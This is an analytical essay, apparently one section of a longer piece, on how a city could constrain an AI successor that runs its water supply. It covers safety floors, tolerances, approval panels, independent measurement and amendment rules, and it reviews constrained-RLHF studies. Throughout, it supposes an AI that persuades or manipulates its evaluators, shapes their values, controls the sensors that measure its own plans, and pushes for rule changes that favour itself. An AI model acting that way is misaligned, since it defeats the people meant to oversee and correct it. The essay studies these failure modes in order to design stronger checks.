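A tolerance also makes the floor less sensitive to measurement error. A successor exactly as good as its predecessor on five protected dimensions has a 1 in 32 chance of passing a strict floor. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a point, a one-point tolerance raises that chance to about 89 per cent.

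In return, the city loses its automatic protection against small bad trades. A plan scoring (89, 80, 65, 50) gives up ten weighted points of water safety for five of cost performance, and now only the evaluator can stop it. Small losses like this add up if the baseline moves, so the city should measure the tolerance from a fixed level. It should also choose the tolerance before it sees any proposals, because otherwise the successor can argue for whatever tolerance its plan needs. The floor is still rigid at its new level and rejects a score of 88 however much the city would gain.

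### Putting a price on protected points

The city could instead let a proposal breach the floor if it gains enough elsewhere. If the city required 20 unprotected points for each protected point lost, C would pass because it loses 1 point of water safety and gains 70 points elsewhere. E would fail because it loses 30 and gains 80, but would need 600. C gains 70 points per point of water safety lost and E gains about 2.7, so any rate between those figures would separate them.

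When a plan's gains and losses are closer in value, the wrong rate can give the wrong result. A plan that gives up two points of water safety for 30 points elsewhere would leave the city ten weighted points better off, but it fails at a rate of 20 because it needs 40. At a rate of 5, a plan that gives up six points for 35 would pass, although it would leave the city 25 weighted points worse off. If the city is unsure what a protected point is really worth, it should set the rate high, because every breach allowed by a rate at or above that value is an improvement, provided that the scores are right and the list is complete.

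Someone has to set the rate, however, and the successor has an obvious interest in the answer.

The calculation also contains a second rate, because the city must add points of cost performance to points of river health to say that C gains 70 points. If it trusts that method for C, it can also use it for D, which gains 35 points, loses 40, and so fails without a vote. A total of this kind, with water safety at 20, classifies all five proposals correctly. But it leaves the evaluator nothing to decide, and the city is back to a fixed formula that excludes anything not on the list.

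### Asking for stronger approval

Suppose any proposal to breach the floor goes to a new panel of nine people and needs seven votes. Each member approves a good proposal with probability 0.9 and a bad one backed by a misleading case with probability 0.3. If the members err independently, the panel passes about 95 per cent of good proposals and 0.4 per cent of these bad ones.

In the example with 1,000 proposals, the evaluator endorsed 60 good proposals and 60 bad ones that breached the floor. If they resemble C and E, the panel gains the city about 3,400 weighted points from the good ones and loses about 57 from the bad ones, whereas a strict floor rejects all 120. The result reverses if a misleading case fools all nine members or none of them. Bad breaches then pass 30 per cent of the time, and the comparison is between

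$$60 \times 0.947 \times 60 \approx 3{,}409 \text{ gained} \quad \text{and} \quad 60 \times 0.3 \times 220 = 3{,}960 \text{ lost}.$$

The city would have done better to keep the strict floor. Several panels are more useful than one large panel if they have different advisers and briefings, because a mistake in one briefing then misleads only one panel.

Delaying the vote would give the effect of a persuasive conversation time to fade, as it did when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up their experiments with debaters. But the city would forgo C's savings during the delay, and at the pace of OpenAI's recent releases, the model that made the proposal could be replaced within a six-month wait.

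None of this affects D, which doesn't breach the floor and needs only ordinary approval. The city could require seven votes for any plan that lowers an unprotected dimension by more than 20 points, which would cover D but not B. But for water safety, relying on stronger approval gives up the strict floor's resistance to persuasion, since a successor that could persuade anyone of anything could get a panel to approve E.

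### Finding evaluators the successor has not influenced

People from another city, who have never dealt with the successor, might value the river as residents did before it arrived. With $r = 1$ and accurate information, they would approve B and refuse D, and they would refuse E even without a floor. So if the city could rely on such people, it would need the floor only to stop them from approving C.

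Evaluators free of the successor's influence may be hard to find. People in the other city may use the same AI, and somebody still has to explain the plan to them. They also don't swim in the river or pay the bills. Kanwal and Tran add that asking people about their preferences helps to form those preferences. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. A questionnaire may therefore influence evaluators even if the successor hasn't.

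The city could also record residents' values before it installs the successor. This avoids a bias that Kanwal and Tran describe, in which people come to value an option more because they have chosen it. If the record puts $r$ at 1, D fails. If residents' answers range from 0.8 to 1.2 depending on the wording, the record still supports B but can't settle whether D fails. It also can't help with anything nobody thought to ask about, such as the groundwater, and it preserves whatever mistakes residents were making at the time, such as Bob's belief in conspiracy theories.

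The record is more useful for flagging plans that need review than for deciding whether to accept them. When today's evaluators approve a plan that the record would rule out, the city can pause to find out what changed their minds. If they learned that the river refills the wells, a hydrologist can confirm it. If they have only got used to a dirty river, the city has reason to refuse or to wait. This delays some good plans, but it allows people to revise their views as they learn.

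### Taking measurement away from the successor

The successor may run the sensors that show whether its own plan is safe. Suppose E's loss of water safety goes undetected with probability 0.1 because of wrong scores. Adding a second laboratory that misses the loss equally often, but independently, reduces that probability to 0.01. However, the second laboratory may also wrongly fail a good plan, and the benefit shrinks if the laboratories share the successor's data or assumptions.

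C still fails under accurate measurement because its true score is 89. Accurate measurement would stop D if the successor won approval by claiming that the river would stay at 20 instead of falling to 10. The city therefore needs outside measurements of the river too, even though the river isn't protected. These measurements wouldn't stop D if the successor won approval by changing how much the evaluators care about the river.

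A laboratory can test only today's water, so to judge the water a plan would produce next year, the city needs an independent forecast or a trial in one district. A trial would soon expose a treatment plan that lets bacteria through, but it would be much less useful for a plan that drains an aquifer over twenty years.

### Who may amend the list

The city will eventually want to change what it protects, perhaps because it has learned about the groundwater. If ordinary endorsement can amend the list, a successor that wants E can first propose removing water safety and then propose E, so the floor would delay E by only one vote. If nobody can amend the list, the groundwater can never be added, and the city remains bound by the choices of people who knew less than it does.

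Constitutions with unamendable clauses show both dangers. Article V of the United States Constitution barred amendments before 1808 to the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have prevented any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery four years later.

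Germany's Basic Law of 1949 supports the opposite view. Its drafters had seen parliament vote away its own powers in 1933, and Article 79(3) bars amendments that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy, among others. Defenders of a floor similarly argue that some things should remain protected even if a majority is persuaded to give them up.

Even an unamendable clause needs somebody to interpret it. In 1970 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld an amendment allowing secret surveillance that the target could not challenge in court, though three of the eight judges thought it violated Article 79(3). The constitution of Honduras banned presidential re-election and forbade amending the ban, but in 2015 Supreme Court judges declared the ban inapplicable. A successor faced with a permanent floor could similarly leave the list unchanged and argue about what counts as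 water safety.

Many constitutions make some changes harder than others without making them impossible. South Africa's requires a three-quarters vote of the National Assembly to change its founding values and a two-thirds vote to change most other provisions. It also requires a three-quarters vote to change the three-quarters rule, since otherwise a two-thirds majority could lower that threshold and then change the founding values. Sweden requires parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between.

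The city could copy either method. The table uses the same panel members as before, who approve a good amendment with probability 0.9 and a misleading one with probability 0.3. In the last column, a misleading amendment fools either everyone on a panel or nobody, but separate panels err independently.

| Procedure | Good amendment passes | Misleading one passes if members err separately | Misleading one passes if each panel errs as a whole |
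|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine | 99.9% | 9.9% | 30% |
| Seven of nine | 94.7% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Majority on each of two panels | 99.8% | 1.0% | 9% |
| No amendment allowed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If an argument fools everybody on a panel, raising that panel's threshold gives no extra protection, but adding a second panel does, as long as the argument doesn't work there too. The city could add further protection by letting an amendment take effect only after the next succession, so that the AI arguing for it would not be the one to use it.

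Making additions to the list easy and removals hard has risks, even though an addition seems only to make the rule safer. Adding cost performance would block B, and an AI could propose protecting whatever it does best in order to shut out its rivals. Additions could instead expire after a few years unless a new panel renews them. The city could then protect the groundwater quickly without binding its successors to every current worry.

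### Training models to win approval within a limit

Researchers have tried some of these repairs on a small scale when training language models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. Training then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a version with a separate cost model that predicts how harmful a response is, so the language model learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping predicted harm within a limit. The reward model's score resembles endorsement, and the limit on predicted harm resembles a floor.

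After three rounds of training, people judged 2.45 per cent of the model's responses harmful, compared with 53.08 per cent for the original model, and found the new model more helpful. The method adjusts the exchange rate between helpfulness and harm during training, according to how much harm the model is causing. The researchers also tested seven fixed rates, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low rates sacrificed one aim for the other, and even the moderate rates did worse than the adjusted one.

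A limit on a loss can imply an exchange rate. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate the penalty for harm that a given limit implies, then choose among a model's responses by subtracting that penalty from their helpfulness. In their tests, a lower penalty led to more harm than the limit allowed, and a higher one reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. If the city limited the total water safety it was willing to lose over many proposals, it would be choosing an exchange rate without stating it.

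These limits apply to average harm. *Safe RLHF* starts from a limit on every response but relaxes it because that is hard to guarantee, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes many other methods that do the same. An average can hide serious failures. Water that scores 95 on 49 days and 40 on the fiftieth averages 93.9, comfortably above the floor. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, penalises each harmful response, so harmless ones can't make up for it. They compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in turn:

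| Starting model | Method | Responses within the limit | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | 80.7% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 53.7% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | 91.5% | +0.16 |

On the Llama model, SACPO gained the most helpfulness but, as expected, also left the most responses over the limit. RePO improved both scores on both models. But the starting models exceeded the limit more than half the time, so both scores had plenty of room to improve. A successor to a system that is already good may have much less room to improve on both.

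The models that produced these scores had also guided RePO's training. When GPT-4 judged responses to a partly different set of prompts, it rated only 72 and 69 per cent of RePO's responses safe. Harder prompts may explain some of that gap, but it is still a reason to use an evaluator that played no part in the training. A general-purpose judge may, however, fail to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. In the 2026 experiments on the price of harm, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for two specialised models. An evaluator who likes a plan may likewise overrate its safety.

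In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a final test that can reject the trained model. They calculate a cautious upper estimate of its average harm on prompts kept out of training. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the method returns no model, and the developer can keep the old one. None of 30 trials produced an unsafe model, but every candidate passed the test, so the trials never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model. The method's safety guarantee also assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts.

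If the city used such a test with a one-point tolerance and 90 per cent confidence, it would reject C about nine times in ten, because C's true loss is exactly one point and a cautious estimate will usually be higher. The city would have to set its tolerance above one point to be confident of accepting a loss as small as C's.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent to a floor at the predecessor's level. Its method compares the new model's harm scores with the starting model's across the whole range, from the mildest responses to the worst. The starting model gave safe responses 55 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent after Safe RLHF and between 88 and 97 per cent for seven versions of the new method. The safest version was less helpful than Safe RLHF by the reward model's scores, but three others reached about 96 per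 cent and were about as helpful. However, the method requires only that the total improvement be large enough in the parts of the range where the new model is better. In principle, a model could meet that requirement while its worst responses got worse, which a true floor would rule out.

A city that repeatedly replaces its systems also needs each one to be safe. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) aim to keep every version of a model they run during training within the limits. They add $\eta \log m$ to the goal, where $m$ is the margin left before the model reaches a limit and $\eta$ sets the term's strength. The penalty grows without bound as the margin approaches zero. In their experiments, a more conventional method came closer to the best achievable reward but repeatedly crossed the limit. Their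 guarantee requires a safe starting model and many human judgments. Halving the permitted error can multiply the number of judgments in their bound by up to 256.

The same formula would give the city a price that rises as water safety falls. Suppose that 85 is the lowest safe score and $\eta$ is 50. Going from 90 to 89 then costs

$$50 \log \frac{90 - 85}{89 - 85} \approx 11.2$$

unprotected points, which C can easily pay. Going from 87 to 86 costs about 35, and no gain can pay for a fall to 85, so E fails. This avoids a sudden cliff at the predecessor's score, but somebody has to justify both the 85 and the 50.

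The experiments are more informative about how to write a limit than about whether a more capable successor would respect the limit's purpose. Most of them used small models, with eight billion parameters or fewer, and more capable models often did the judging. In a succession, the judges would probably be less capable than the system they judge. The reward and cost models also stayed fixed during each round of training, and the language model could not talk to the people who set the limit. The results give some support to tolerances, adjustable penalties and independent tests, but they can't show whether a city could keep a successor from influencing its evaluators.
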